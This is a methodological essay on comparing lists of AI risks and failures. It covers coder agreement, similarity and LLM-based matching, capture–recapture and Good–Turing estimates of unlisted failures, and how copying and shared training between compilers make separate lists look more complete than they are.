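The Jaccard index here compares the sets of labels that two coders gave a passage. Unlike kappa, it does not correct for chance, so the two rows can't be compared. On both questions, agreement between the model and people was at least as high as agreement among people.

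An example in the paper shows how two coders can differ without either misreading the text. The chipmaker Intel warns in one document that language models may amplify biases, and that people can manipulate them to spread "misinformation, phishing emails, or social engineering attacks". The published labels are discrimination and fraud. Another coder could reasonably add disinformation, and the two coders would then share two of three labels, a Jaccard index of 0.67.

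If two people separately labelled the same document, their labels for a typical passage would overlap by only about half to two-thirds. Some of the apparent difference between two lists could therefore arise because different people coded them. The effect on a whole list is probably smaller, because a coder who overlooks a subdomain in one entry may find it in another, and because list entries tend to be clearer than passages from annual reports.

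Saeri and colleagues' study has eight authors, five of whom also worked on the repository, so it is not quite the outside test that the repository still needs.

### Why text similarity always finds a match

Software can apply one rule consistently to thousands of entries, but the rule may be poor. A common method, one of the two that IBM offers, compares embeddings, which are numerical representations of the entries' texts. The program scores the similarity between a starting entry and every target entry, then picks the target with the highest score.

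Some target always has the highest score, so if the starting entry is "AI welfare" and the target list contains only security weaknesses, the program still returns one of those weaknesses. Unless it can answer "none", coverage will be 100% for any two lists.

In *Taxonomy-Aligned Risk Extraction from 10-K Filings with Autonomous Improvement Using LLMs*, Dolphin, Dursun and colleagues (2026) sorted the business risks in American companies' annual filings into 140 categories. Their program proposed 16,615 assignments. A language model then rated each one from 1 to 5, and the team kept the 10,688 (64%) that were rated 4 or 5. Accepting 3s as well would have added only 599, so the cut-off made little difference, but skipping the check would have let in thousands of poor matches.

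An easier remedy is a no-match threshold, a similarity score below which the program records no counterpart. This removes the most absurd matches, but Dolphin and colleagues warn that similarity scores alone are not enough to detect bad ones. One reason is that most entries about AI risk contain words such as "model", "system" and "harm", so two entries can score fairly high while describing different problems.

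A random baseline can help distinguish real matches from chance similarity. Shen (2026) used one in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* to link 14 recurring topics in *Wall Street Journal* articles to MIT's 24 subdomains. Each topic was a set of characteristic words. Shen made 5,000 scrambled versions of each by swapping its words for others about as common in the articles, then measured how similar the scrambled versions were to each subdomain. A real match should score well above the scrambled versions.

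Suppose a topic scores 0.50 against one subdomain and 0.40 against another. If its scrambled versions average 0.45 against the first and 0.20 against the second, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, the first score is one standard deviation above its baseline and the second is four above. The second subdomain is the more convincing match, although only the first would pass a threshold of 0.45.

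Shen's method still cannot record that a topic fits none of the subdomains, because it always divides a total weight of 100% among them. Shen partly addressed this by hand, reading 20 articles from each of the 18 original topics and dropping four that had little to do with AI risk.

The method can also give a domain no weight even though the newspaper covered its subject. Three of MIT's seven domains, including the one for unsafe and unreliable systems, received no weight from any topic. Yet the articles included one about a chatbot's "unhinged responses" and another about human extinction. Such articles evidently did not dominate any topic enough to give that domain weight.

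### When language models judge the matches

A language model given both definitions can output "none", but it may be biased towards "yes". *LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) tested an open model on 120 pairs, each combining a risk with a use of AI to which it should not apply. In one pair, the risk was discrimination and the use was a system that changes a car's lane according to fixed sensor readings. The model wrongly affirmed the risk in 32 pairs. When the researchers reworded the prompt to state that the risk did not apply, the errors rose to 55. ChatGPT had written the pairs, so some may be debatable, but the rewording alone changed at least 23 answers. IBM's other automatic method, which relies on a language model's answers, could have the same bias.

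Some researchers use several models or ask the same model more than once. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used three models to sort 6,639 incidents into 20 entries or mark them "out of scope", and treated disagreement among the models as a sign of doubt. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), a model classified each incident three times, and the researchers kept the categories that appeared at least twice. Repetition reduces random variation and comparing models identifies difficult cases, but neither catches a misunderstanding that persists across runs or that all the models share.

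Agreement can also vary sharply by category and subject. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), two people applying a taxonomy of reasoning errors reached a kappa of 0.91. Two language models applying it to 600 answers agreed 71% of the time overall and 90% of the time on answers with no failure, but never on "confidence snowballing", in which an early mistake spreads through the rest of the reasoning. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares a model with human raters at recognising whether an incident involved a given kind of event. For injuries from self-driving vehicles, kappa was 0.51 between the model and people, compared with 0.80 among people. For chatbot incidents, the model did as well as the people.

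A project on the coverage of MIT's subdomains published an error of this kind. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) introduced a pilot that used a language model to label more than 950 laws, policies and similar documents. The team chose the model after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents, according to CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that took part. The preliminary results put "governance failure" among the most covered subdomains.

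The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* now warns that the model did not understand the subdomain for regulation that is too weak or too slow well enough for anyone to rely on the result. The model may have applied that label to documents that merely discussed regulation, which nearly all of them do. Six documents were too few to test 24 subdomains well. Checking several of the model's labels in each subdomain would have given people a much better chance of catching the mistake before publication.

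## What overlap implies about failures on no list

Even a careful comparison of two failure lists covers only failures that at least one compiler wrote down. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake, since they never see most of them. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch are marked, the first batch was probably about half of all the fish in the lake. This method, capture–recapture, estimates the size of a population from the overlap between two samples.

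Software engineers use capture-recapture to estimate how many defects their inspectors have missed. Applied to two failure lists, it would use the number of shared entries to estimate how many failures are on neither list. No published study appears to have applied it to lists of AI failures. Working through the method is still useful because it shows what must be true before we can infer anything from overlap about failures that nobody listed.

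### From shared entries to missing ones

Suppose a system can fail in *N* ways, and two compilers look for failures without consulting each other. The first finds any given failure with probability *p*₁ and the second with probability *p*₂. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, give the probabilities for two inspectors looking for defects in a product, and the same ones apply here:

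| Where the failure appears | Probability | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | *p*₁*p*₂ | *Np*₁*p*₂ |
| Only on the first | *p*₁(1 − *p*₂) | *Np*₁(1 − *p*₂) |
| Only on the second | *p*₂(1 − *p*₁) | *Np*₂(1 − *p*₁) |
| On neither | (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) | *N*(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) |

The first list should have about *Np*₁ entries and the second about *Np*₂. Call the actual lengths *n*₁ and *n*₂, and the number of shared entries *m*. Multiplying the two lengths gives roughly *N*²*p*₁*p*₂, and dividing by *m*, which is roughly *Np*₁*p*₂, leaves *N*:

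estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

The probabilities cancel, so nobody needs to know how thorough either compiler was. Subtracting the different entries on the two lists, *n*₁ + *n*₂ − *m*, gives the number that both compilers missed:

estimated number on neither list = (*n*₁ − *m*)(*n*₂ − *m*) ÷ *m*

The formula breaks down when the lists share nothing, and it tends to overshoot when they share very little. Chapman's correction deals with both problems:

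estimated total = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) ÷ (*m* + 1) − 1

The corrected capture–recapture formula always produces a number, but not always a useful one. For two lists of 50 entries with nothing in common, it estimates a total of 2,600. *Context Engineering* (2026), a paper on working with AI assistants that credits Eick and others with bringing capture–recapture to software inspection, has an example at the other extreme. One reviewer found no defects and the other found 12. The corrected estimate is 12, which would mean that none remained, but a reviewer who finds nothing provides no evidence about what the other one missed.

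Inspectors use these estimates to decide when to stop. If they have mostly found different defects, many more probably remain, and another round of inspection is worthwhile. Kläs, Nakao and colleagues (2008) say in *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* that at least four inspectors are necessary for suitable estimates. Most comparisons of failure lists involve only two lists.

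### Two hospital teams and the same antibiotics

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2009), in *Is failure mode and effect analysis reliable?*, ran an experiment unusually well suited to the method. They asked two teams to apply FMEA to the same process, the use of the intravenous antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin for adult hospital patients. Each team had seven members, including a senior doctor, pharmacists and at least one nurse, and met four times for 90 minutes. Both teams worked under the same hospital policies, and the researchers gave them the same first and last steps of the process.

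Each team found 50 failures, and the two lists had 17 in common. These counts give an estimated total of 50 × 50 ÷ 17, or about 147, a figure that does not come from the researchers. The teams had found 83 different failures between them, so about 64 would be on neither list. Chapman's correction lowers the total slightly, to between 143 and 144. The usual formula for sampling error gives a 95% interval of roughly 101 to 186 for the corrected total. Even if every assumption holds, the number of unlisted failures could be anywhere from about 18 to 103.

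The researchers describe the agreement as 17%. Shebl's doctoral thesis, *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (2010), which gives a fuller account of the experiment, shows that this is the 17 shared failures divided by the combined total of 100 entries. That total counts each shared failure twice, so two identical lists would score only 50%. The Jaccard index, which divides by the 83 distinct failures, is 20%, and each list covers 34% of the other.

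The count of 17 matches depends on judgement. Where one team had gone into more detail, Shebl matched a single entry to two or three on the other list, so the 17 matches involve 18 entries from the first team and 19 from the second. Merging the finer entries leaves lists of 49 and 48, and the estimated total falls from 147 to 138. Some matches are rather loose. One pairs a failure to check laboratory results before treatment with a failure to send the laboratory a sample. Another pairs being unable to find a doctor to write the prescription with doctors failing to write it. Without those two matches, the original lists would share 15 entries, the estimated total would rise from 147 to 167, and the estimated number on neither list would rise from 64 to 82.

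The teams also disagreed about priorities. FMEA teams often score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores. For the shared failures, the second team's scores added up to nearly four times the first team's. The two lists had none of their five highest-scoring failures in common, so a hospital that could fix only five problems would have fixed a different five depending on which team it had asked.

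Both teams had missed some failures. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the lists with the hospitals' incident reports and found 22 relevant incidents over three years. Nine were of types that neither team had listed: seven omitted doses and two prescriptions for the wrong route (the way a drug enters the body). A consultant who reviewed the lists also pointed out that neither mentioned checking for allergies.

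Nine out of 22 is 41%, close to the 44% of failures (64 of 147) estimated by capture–recapture to be on neither list. The resemblance is probably a coincidence, because the nine incidents represent only two types of failure. It is also debatable whether the teams had overlooked omitted doses entirely. The hospital's staff had reported the missed doses themselves, but both teams had listed two possible causes, a drug being out of stock and a patient having no tube in place to receive it.

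### Which assumptions fail for lists of AI failures

The hospital experiment nearly meets the method's requirements because the two teams studied the same process at the same time and worked separately. Published lists of AI failures rarely come as close.

| Assumption | How AI failure lists depart from it | Likely effect on the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Both compilers draw on one fixed set of failures | Lists differ in date and scope | Too high if each compiler excludes subjects the other includes |
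| Entries are the same size | One list's "security attacks" may be ten entries on another | Could go either way |
| The mapper matches entries correctly | Careful mappers often disagree | Too high if the mapper misses matches, too low if the mapper accepts false ones |
| The compilers work independently | Compilers read and borrow from earlier lists | Too low |
| Every failure has the same chance of an entry | Some failures are famous and others obscure | Usually too low |

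The formula can still be used when the two lists have different dates. If new failures have emerged since the first list, the second list contains more entries without a match, and the formula estimates the total at the time of the second list. The estimate does not cover failures of systems that nobody has built yet.

A difference in scope is a bigger problem. Suppose two compilers' scopes each include 100 possible failures, but only 20 fall within both. If each compiler finds half of the failures in their scope, each list has 50 entries and they share about five. The formula estimates a total of 500 failures, although the two scopes together contain only 180.

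The breadth of the entries can change the estimate even when the compilers' knowledge stays the same. In the earlier invented comparison between a list of five broad entries and a list of 20 narrow ones, grouping the narrow entries produced two lists of five with four in common. The formula then gives a total of 6.25, and the lists already contain six different entries, so almost nothing seems to be missing. Dividing the broad entries instead produced lists of 36 and 20 with 16 in common. The estimated total is then 45, with five failures on neither list. Both estimates could be right at their own level of detail, but the first would mislead an engineer who needed to know about specific attacks.

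Matching is another source of error, as it was for the warfarin clinic's two lists. Capture–recapture divides by the number of matches, so when that number is small, a few doubtful pairs can change the estimated total by dozens.

### When some failures are easier to notice

The assumption of equal chances is the least realistic of the five. Nearly anyone who lists a chatbot's failures will think of invented facts, but far fewer will think of an attack that disturbs the computer's memory.

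Suppose there are 200 failures in all. Fifty are conspicuous, and each has a probability of 0.8 of appearing on any given list. The other 150 are obscure, and each has a probability of 0.1. Two compilers work independently:

| | Conspicuous | Obscure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures that exist | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Expected on each list | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Expected on both lists | 32 | 1.5 | 33.5 |
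| Expected on neither list | 2 | 121.5 | 123.5 |

The formula gives 55 × 55 ÷ 33.5, or about 90 failures. Together the lists contain 76.5 distinct failures, so by this estimate about 14 are missing, but the real number is nearly 124. Each list contains 61% of the other's entries, so a reader could easily conclude that the compilers had found most of the failures.

The error arises because the same failures are easy for both compilers. With unequal chances, the expected number of shared entries is *N* times the average of *p*₁ × *p*₂ across all failures, so the formula gives roughly

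*N* × (average *p*₁ × average *p*₂) ÷ (average of *p*₁ × *p*₂)

In the example, both averages are 0.275 and their product is 0.076, while the average of the products is 0.168, so the estimate is 45% of the true total. Unequal chances would not bias the estimate if the failures that one compiler noticed easily were no easier than others for the second compiler, because the product of the averages would then equal the average of the products.

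Differences in the compilers' expertise can also make the estimate too high, because they reduce the overlap. Suppose there are 100 technical failures and 100 legal ones. An engineer lists each technical failure with probability 0.5 and each legal one with probability 0.1, and a lawyer does the reverse. Each list then has about 60 entries, and they share about ten. The formula gives a total of about 360 failures, with 250 on neither list, when there are actually 200, with about 90 on neither list.

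Ecologists who suspect that some species are harder to find than others often estimate only a minimum for the number they have missed. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies related methods to machine learning, mentions one such estimate, Chao's lower bound. When two lists are equally long, the bound equals the simple formula's result, about 64 missing failures for the hospital teams, but it is a minimum that the true number probably exceeds. It still requires each failure to be about as easy for one compiler to find as for the other, so it would not help with the engineer and the lawyer.

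### What more than two lists could add

Two lists provide only three counts: entries on the first alone, on the second alone, and on both. The formula uses all three to estimate the total and each compiler's thoroughness, so none are left to test its assumptions. A third list allows a simple test. In the example with 200 failures, if the estimated total of 90 were correct, a third compiler of the same kind who also listed 55 would be expected to add about eight new entries. The true expected number is about 14. A researcher who saw 14 new entries would have reason to suspect that the estimate of 90 was too low.

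Wang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting*, describe four kinds of model for data from several inspectors. In the simplest, every bug is equally likely to be found and every inspector is equally likely to find it. The second allows inspectors to differ, as the two-list formula already does. The third allows bugs to differ, and the fourth allows both. They applied such models to crowdtesting projects, in which a company asks many people online to test an app, and treated each successive batch of reports as another sample.

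Their worked example for the fourth model has six batches that together reveal 12 different bugs. Some appear in several batches, so there are 22 sightings in all, and seven of the bugs appear in only one batch. The calculation starts from the share of sightings that are not one-offs:

*C* = 1 − 7/22 = 0.68

If all bugs were equally easy to find, the estimated total would be 12 ÷ 0.68, or 17.6. Because some bugs are easier to find than others, the model adds an allowance based on how strongly the repeat sightings concentrate on a few bugs. One bug appears in five of the six batches, so the allowance is large, at 6.4. The total comes to 24, twice the number testers had found.

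Wang and colleagues tested their system on 218 projects and report a median error below 3% in the second half of testing. They presumably measured error against the number of bugs found by the end of each project, the total they use elsewhere in their analysis. If so, the error leaves out bugs that no tester ever reported, which are the ones that matter most here.

To use such a model on failure lists, a researcher would need a table with a row for each list and a column for each failure, all at the same level of detail. The MIT AI Risk Repository already has something like this for its 74 documents and 24 subdomains. But even the rarest subdomain, AI welfare, appears in two documents, so *C* is 1 and the estimated total is 24, with nothing missing. That result mostly reflects how broad the subdomains are and how the team drew them to fit the documents. A more informative estimate would use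 the repository's 1,725 individual entries, but someone would first have to match them with one another.

### Estimating from failures seen only once

One-offs are also the basis of a method that estimates something different. It leaves aside how many failures are missing and asks how likely the next one is to be new. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. If *n* observations include *s* failures that occurred exactly once, then

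estimated chance that the next failure is new = *s* ÷ *n*

To see why, suppose we remove one observation at random. It would be new to someone who had seen only the others if its failure occurred nowhere else in the data, and the proportion of such observations is *s*/*n*.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose this estimate for deciding when to release software. They argue that the chance of meeting a new defect matters more than the number of defects, because ten defects behind an obscure menu affect fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. They also show that the estimate is too high on average, because it treats every defect seen once as a sign of unseen defects, even though some are common defects that happened to turn up only once.

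The "upper bound" is above the true value on average, but not in every sample. In one of their simulations, with 20 equally common bugs and 50 user encounters, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true value averaged 7.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 57% of samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee for single samples, taken from earlier work by McAllester and Ortiz. With 95% confidence, the estimate is within about 5 percentage points of the true value for 10,000 independent observations, but only within about 52 points for 100. The typical error is smaller than these limits, but a few dozen list entries would be a weak basis for any guarantee.

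A more basic problem with failure lists is that whoever compiles one normally records each failure once, no matter how often it happens, so every entry is a one-off and the formula gives 100%. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas exclude curated lists with a single entry per bug for this reason. Pooling several lists does not solve the problem. The two hospital lists contain 66 unmatched entries out of 100, so the formula gives 66%, which is just the share of the other team's findings that each team missed.

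The method needs records of how often people meet each failure, such as automatic crash reports. Collections of AI incidents come closer to this than lists do, though journalists and volunteers don't record a random sample of what goes wrong. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* sorted incidents into the same categories as the risks in the MIT repository and in the documentation that developers publish with their models, so readers can compare how common each category is in the three sources. However, it used categories chosen beforehand, so the comparison was not designed to count failures that no category describes.

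Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, come nearest to estimating unseen AI failures, though they use test sessions instead of lists. A developer runs the system on tasks typical of its future use to estimate the chance that the next session will contain a new kind of failure. A developer who recalculates this chance after every session and stops as soon as it looks low will sometimes stop because of a lucky run. The team therefore calculate an upper limit on the chance that should hold throughout testing with 95% probability, whenever the developer stops.

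They tried this on nearly 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which they had identified 538 types of failure. The chance of a new type started at about 15% and fell slowly. Developers would have needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify with this method that the chance was below 10%. In 97.3% of 1,000 simulated trials, the true chance stayed within the method's upper limit throughout the first 3,000 sessions.

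Li and colleagues note that a very coarse set of failure types can allow testing to stop sooner, since fewer failures then count as new. They also point out that their method ignores how much damage a failure does, so a catastrophic failure that occurs once in a million sessions would hardly affect the estimate.

### What low and high overlap allow a reader to infer

If two lists have the same scope and level of detail, low overlap is good evidence that each is incomplete, but whether many failures are on neither list depends on why the overlap is low. Two generalists who each found a random third of the failures would together have missed many. An engineer who listed every technical failure and a lawyer who listed every legal one would have no entries in common, but together they would have missed none. The reader therefore needs to know how the compilers worked, and whether their unmatched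 entries fall into different specialities or are scattered across the subject.

High overlap between independent lists supports a narrower conclusion, that few failures remain of the kind both compilers notice easily. In the example with 200 failures, the two lists together miss only two of the 50 conspicuous failures but about 121 of the 150 obscure ones. A third compiler with the same habits would find only about 12 of those 121. Incident reports or a compiler with different expertise would be better sources for the rest, as the hospital's records were for omitted doses.

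## Whether the agreeing lists were independent

Two failure lists can agree because their compilers each found the same failures in similar systems. They can also agree because one compiler copied from the other or both copied from an older list. Or the compilers may have worked separately but had similar training and read similar evidence, so they thought of the same failures.

Suppose two lists both include model theft. If each compiler found it while investigating a different company, the two findings are independent, and many such matches would suggest that the compilers had found most of what there was to find. If one compiler copied the entry, the match shows only that this person thought it worth keeping. If both are security engineers who learnt about model theft on the same course, each did think of it, but both may have missed hazards their training didn't cover, such as people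 becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots. Matches that result from copying or shared training are therefore not evidence that the lists are nearly complete.

### Borrowing that compilers acknowledge

Compilers often say what they borrowed, so readers can trace some of it. Slattery and colleagues adapted both of the MIT repository's taxonomies from earlier ones. The causal taxonomy came from Roman Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which sorts dangers by what makes a system dangerous and when. The 24 subdomains came from *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), by Laura Weidinger and others. The MIT team chose both partly because other researchers had cited them so often. But compilers of other lists have probably used a popular taxonomy too, and if they have, their entries will fit neatly into categories adapted from it.

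Both of these taxonomies are among the 74 documents in the collection, along with two more led by Weidinger. This repetition has little effect on the totals. If all three Weidinger documents cover discrimination, counting them as one would lower that subject's 63% share by about a percentage point. The influence of the Weidinger taxonomies on other people's lists could matter more, but nobody has measured it.

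How Slattery and colleagues found their documents gives a rough idea of how closely the documents are connected. Of the first 43, 21 came from database searches, 13 from following citations and 9 from experts. Each of the 13 cites or is cited by another document in the collection. Some of the experts had written documents the team had already chosen, and they would naturally suggest work they knew. A citation may be a criticism, so these links don't prove that anyone copied entries. The team acknowledges that starting from an existing taxonomy gave them a particular "lens", which they tried to limit by working from each document's exact wording.

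Before writing the MLCommons list, Vidgen and colleagues also reviewed more than 25 taxonomies, more than 50 sets of safety tests, and at least ten sets of content rules from technology companies. They then compared their categories with 17 other taxonomies and found them similar. If they had read some of those 17 before writing the list, part of the similarity came from that reading.

Other developers have since adopted the MLCommons categories. Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *SalamahBench*, use them to sort 8,270 harmful prompts for testing Arabic language models, and report that the makers of two newer content filters, Llama Guard 4 and PolyGuard, adopted them too. Repeating the comparison today with these three included would show excellent agreement, mostly because four of the lists would be the same.

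The MIT and MLCommons comparisons are not separate evidence of agreement, because the MIT collection includes the MLCommons taxonomy as one of its 74 documents. It also includes SafetyBench, one of the 17 taxonomies in the MLCommons table.

### Borrowing in standards and model documentation

Standards can inherit material from companies and from older standards. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) lists weaknesses in the neural networks that cars use to recognise their surroundings, such as training data that lacks a particular kind of stop sign. All four authors work for the engineering company Bosch, and they report that their idea of organising the subject around "safety concerns" inspired ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification on AI safety in road vehicles. If a mapper finds the same weaknesses in both documents,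 the company and the standards body may therefore not have discovered them separately.

A crosswalk on NIST's website compares the institute's AI Risk Management Framework with two international standards, ISO/IEC 5338 and ISO/IEC 5339. It describes the three documents as independent but with "some shared foundations" in ISO/IEC 22989, a standard that defines AI terms. According to the crosswalk, the discussion of trustworthiness in ISO/IEC 5339 comes mostly from ISO/IEC 22989 and another standard, ISO/IEC 24028. If the same qualities appear in ISO/IEC 5339, 22989 and 24028, they therefore largely come from one discussion and are not three independent findings.

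Borrowing can make lists within one family more alike while keeping them different from lists in another. According to the crosswalk, ISO/IEC 5339 does not align exactly with NIST's framework because of the older sources. Five of NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI have counterparts in ISO/IEC 5339, but "safe" and "privacy-enhanced" do not. ISO/IEC 5339 also has entries for controllability, predictability and dependability, which NIST's list lacks.

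Copying is much more extensive in model cards, the documents that developers publish to describe their models. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* examined 461,181 cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and found 64,116 with sections related to risk. Ninety-six per cent of those sections were exact duplicates, and nearly 53,000 cards had kept the website's default template. Removing the copies left 2,672 cards. The researchers suspect that many developers who adapt an existing model also reuse its risk section. Counting every card as a separate opinion would make a few developers' views look like agreement among thousands.

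### What a common source does to the estimate

Borrowing can badly distort capture–recapture, which estimates the total number of failures by multiplying the lengths of two lists and dividing by the number of shared entries. Suppose there are 200 failures, all equally easy to notice, and two compilers each list 60. If they work independently, their lists will have about 60 × 60 ÷ 200 = 18 entries in common. The formula then gives 60 × 60 ÷ 18 = 200, the true total.

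Suppose that both compilers copy the same 30 entries from an older list, and each independently finds 30 more among the remaining 170 failures. The lists then share the 30 copied entries and, by chance, about 30 × 30 ÷ 170 = 5.3 of the others. With about 35 shared entries, the formula gives a total of only 102.

The table repeats the calculation for different amounts of copying:

| Copied entries on each list | Shared entries | Different entries on the two lists | Estimated total | Estimated number on neither list | Real number on neither list |
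|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 102 | 200 | 98 | 98 |
| 15 | 26 | 94 | 139 | 45 | 106 |
| 30 | 35 | 85 | 102 | 17 | 115 |
| 45 | 46 | 74 | 78 | 4 | 126 |

As copying increases, the two lists contain fewer failures between them but look more complete. With 45 copied entries each, they miss 126 of the 200 failures, but the formula gives an estimate of only four missed. Coverage is misleading in the same way, because each list's coverage of the other rises from 30% to 77%.

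The results are the same if the second compiler copies directly from the first, and less severe if the compilers copy different parts of a common source. Suppose the older list has 60 entries, and each compiler copies 30 of them at random and then finds 30 other failures. The two new lists would share about 15 of the copied entries and six of the others, and the estimate would be 168.

Reading an earlier list can also make the estimated total too high rather than too low. This happens when the compiler sets out to record what the earlier list lacks, because the two lists will then share few entries.

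### Why separate authorship is not enough

People who never see one another's work can still make the same mistakes. Software engineers encountered this problem with N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program and the majority result is used. If the programs fail independently, they will rarely fail together, and the majority will usually be right.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the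 same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran each version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post about the experiment, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times if the failures had been independent. This happened 1,255 times, nearly ten times as often. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed together.

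Knight and Leveson looked for the faults behind these failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give a wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Every shared fault in the preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both universities, so using two universities did not help. The students also named similar parts of the problem as the hardest.

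A failure that a list omits is like an input on which a program fails. If some failures are hard for anyone to think of, separate compilers will tend to omit the same ones. The compilers may also have more in common than the students did. All but five of the 74 documents in the MIT collection appeared after 2020, and the team accepted only documents in English. Where a document specified a type of AI, that type was most often large language models. Compilers who work in the same few years, on the same kind of system and from much the same literature can miss the same things without copying one another.

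Knight and Leveson suggested another explanation, that testing may remove one programmer's unusual mistakes more easily than mistakes that reflect a common misunderstanding. Similarly, a reviewer of a draft failure list can easily notice what only the person who compiled it forgot, but will probably not notice an omission that most people in the field would make.

### The same experiment with coding agents

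*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. Agents from five vendors produced 69 programs from the 1986 specification, in three programming languages, and 48 passed the acceptance test. On 429 inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

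Changing the language or the vendor did not make the programs independent. Shape of Code reports that two or more Pascal programs failed together on 426 inputs, and that the figure was 424 for both Python and Rust. Only 429 inputs caused two or more programs to fail, so nearly all of them must have done so in every language.

The two studies disagree about what caused the shared faults. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus traced them to a few weaknesses in the specification, while Knight and Leveson believed that none of the faults they found came from it. A failure list's equivalent of a specification is the brief that tells teams what counts as a failure and which systems to consider. If a poor brief causes teams to miss the same failures, giving them different briefs should help, but if the subject itself is difficult, they may miss the same failures anyway.

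The later experiment is also a warning for anyone who uses language models to compile lists. Models from five companies may well share blind spots, as the coding agents did, so a possible failure that all five name has not necessarily been confirmed five times. Combining their answers could still be worthwhile, because majority voting in the experiment substantially reduced the average number of failures even though the programs were not independent.

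### Failures that more than one group missed

Incident records can show whether separate compilers have missed the same thing. In the clearest example, neither of the two hospital teams that analysed the use of intravenous antibiotics had listed omitted doses, which Shebl and colleagues found were the failure staff reported most often.

The teams understood how the hospitals worked. A researcher followed pharmacists on the wards for two weeks, spent two days in the laboratories and drew a separate chart of how patients received the drugs. Its main steps matched those on both teams' charts, but this agreement did not reveal that the teams had left out the most commonly reported failure. Shebl and colleagues concluded that such teams probably need sources of information besides their own experience.

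For AI, *The AI Model Risk Catalog* compares the risks that developers describe in model cards with researchers' risks from the MIT repository and with reports in the AI Incident Database, which draws mainly on the news. The figures are shares of everything each source mentions:

| Category | Developers | Researchers | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
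| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Malicious use and misinformation make up a smaller share of both the developers' and the researchers' lists than of incidents. The comparison describes these as blind spots. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15% of incidents, including one in which criminals used faked videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. The developers' figure for malicious use is 4%, and it is still 4% among the 2,863 risks that remain after removing duplicates, so copying between model cards doesn't explain why it is low.

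This is weaker evidence than the hospital study because it shows how much attention researchers gave each risk, instead of which risks they missed. Researchers clearly know about malicious use if it makes up 17% of the risks they list. The shares also have to add up to 100%, so having many entries on economic harm lowers the share for fraud, even if the list covers fraud thoroughly.

The incident figures have their own bias. A journalist can report a scam the day after it happens, but a gradual rise in inequality is much harder to trace to AI. The researchers make a similar point. Social, economic and environmental harm accounts for 18% of researchers' risks but 4% of incidents, and they regard this emphasis as forward-looking rather than mistaken. Matching the proportions in the news would therefore be a poor aim for a failure list, though the news can still supply missing entries.

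### Why inherited entries can still be sound

A defender of these lists could fairly say that borrowing often reflects careful work. Someone who ignored 25 existing taxonomies would probably write a worse one, and a compiler who reads an old entry critically before keeping it checks it a second time.

There is good evidence that compilers add to or revise what they take from earlier lists. Besides reading earlier taxonomies, Vidgen and colleagues interviewed 12 civil society experts from outside the MLCommons group and refined their own definitions by writing and reviewing test prompts. Abrecht and colleagues expanded an earlier list of nine safety concerns to 14 after discussions with other specialists. The MIT team changed its inherited categories when risks from other documents did not fit them.

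*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* gives a more detailed example. To classify the failures of agents that operate a computer through its screen, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) started from MAST, the taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, and recorded how they adapted its entries. They kept "disobey task specification" because a single agent can also ignore its instructions. They removed "disobey role specification", which makes little sense for an agent working alone. They reinterpreted failures of communication between agents as one agent losing information between steps.

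They then tried the new categories on 122 genuine failures. The most common, at 30%, was an agent repeating an action without noticing that it had no effect. In one case, an agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen kept showing that there were none. This category is partly a reinterpretation of MAST's "step repetition", and it was clearly useful in its new setting. Six of the failures did not fit any of the main categories, which gives some indication of what the inherited structure missed.

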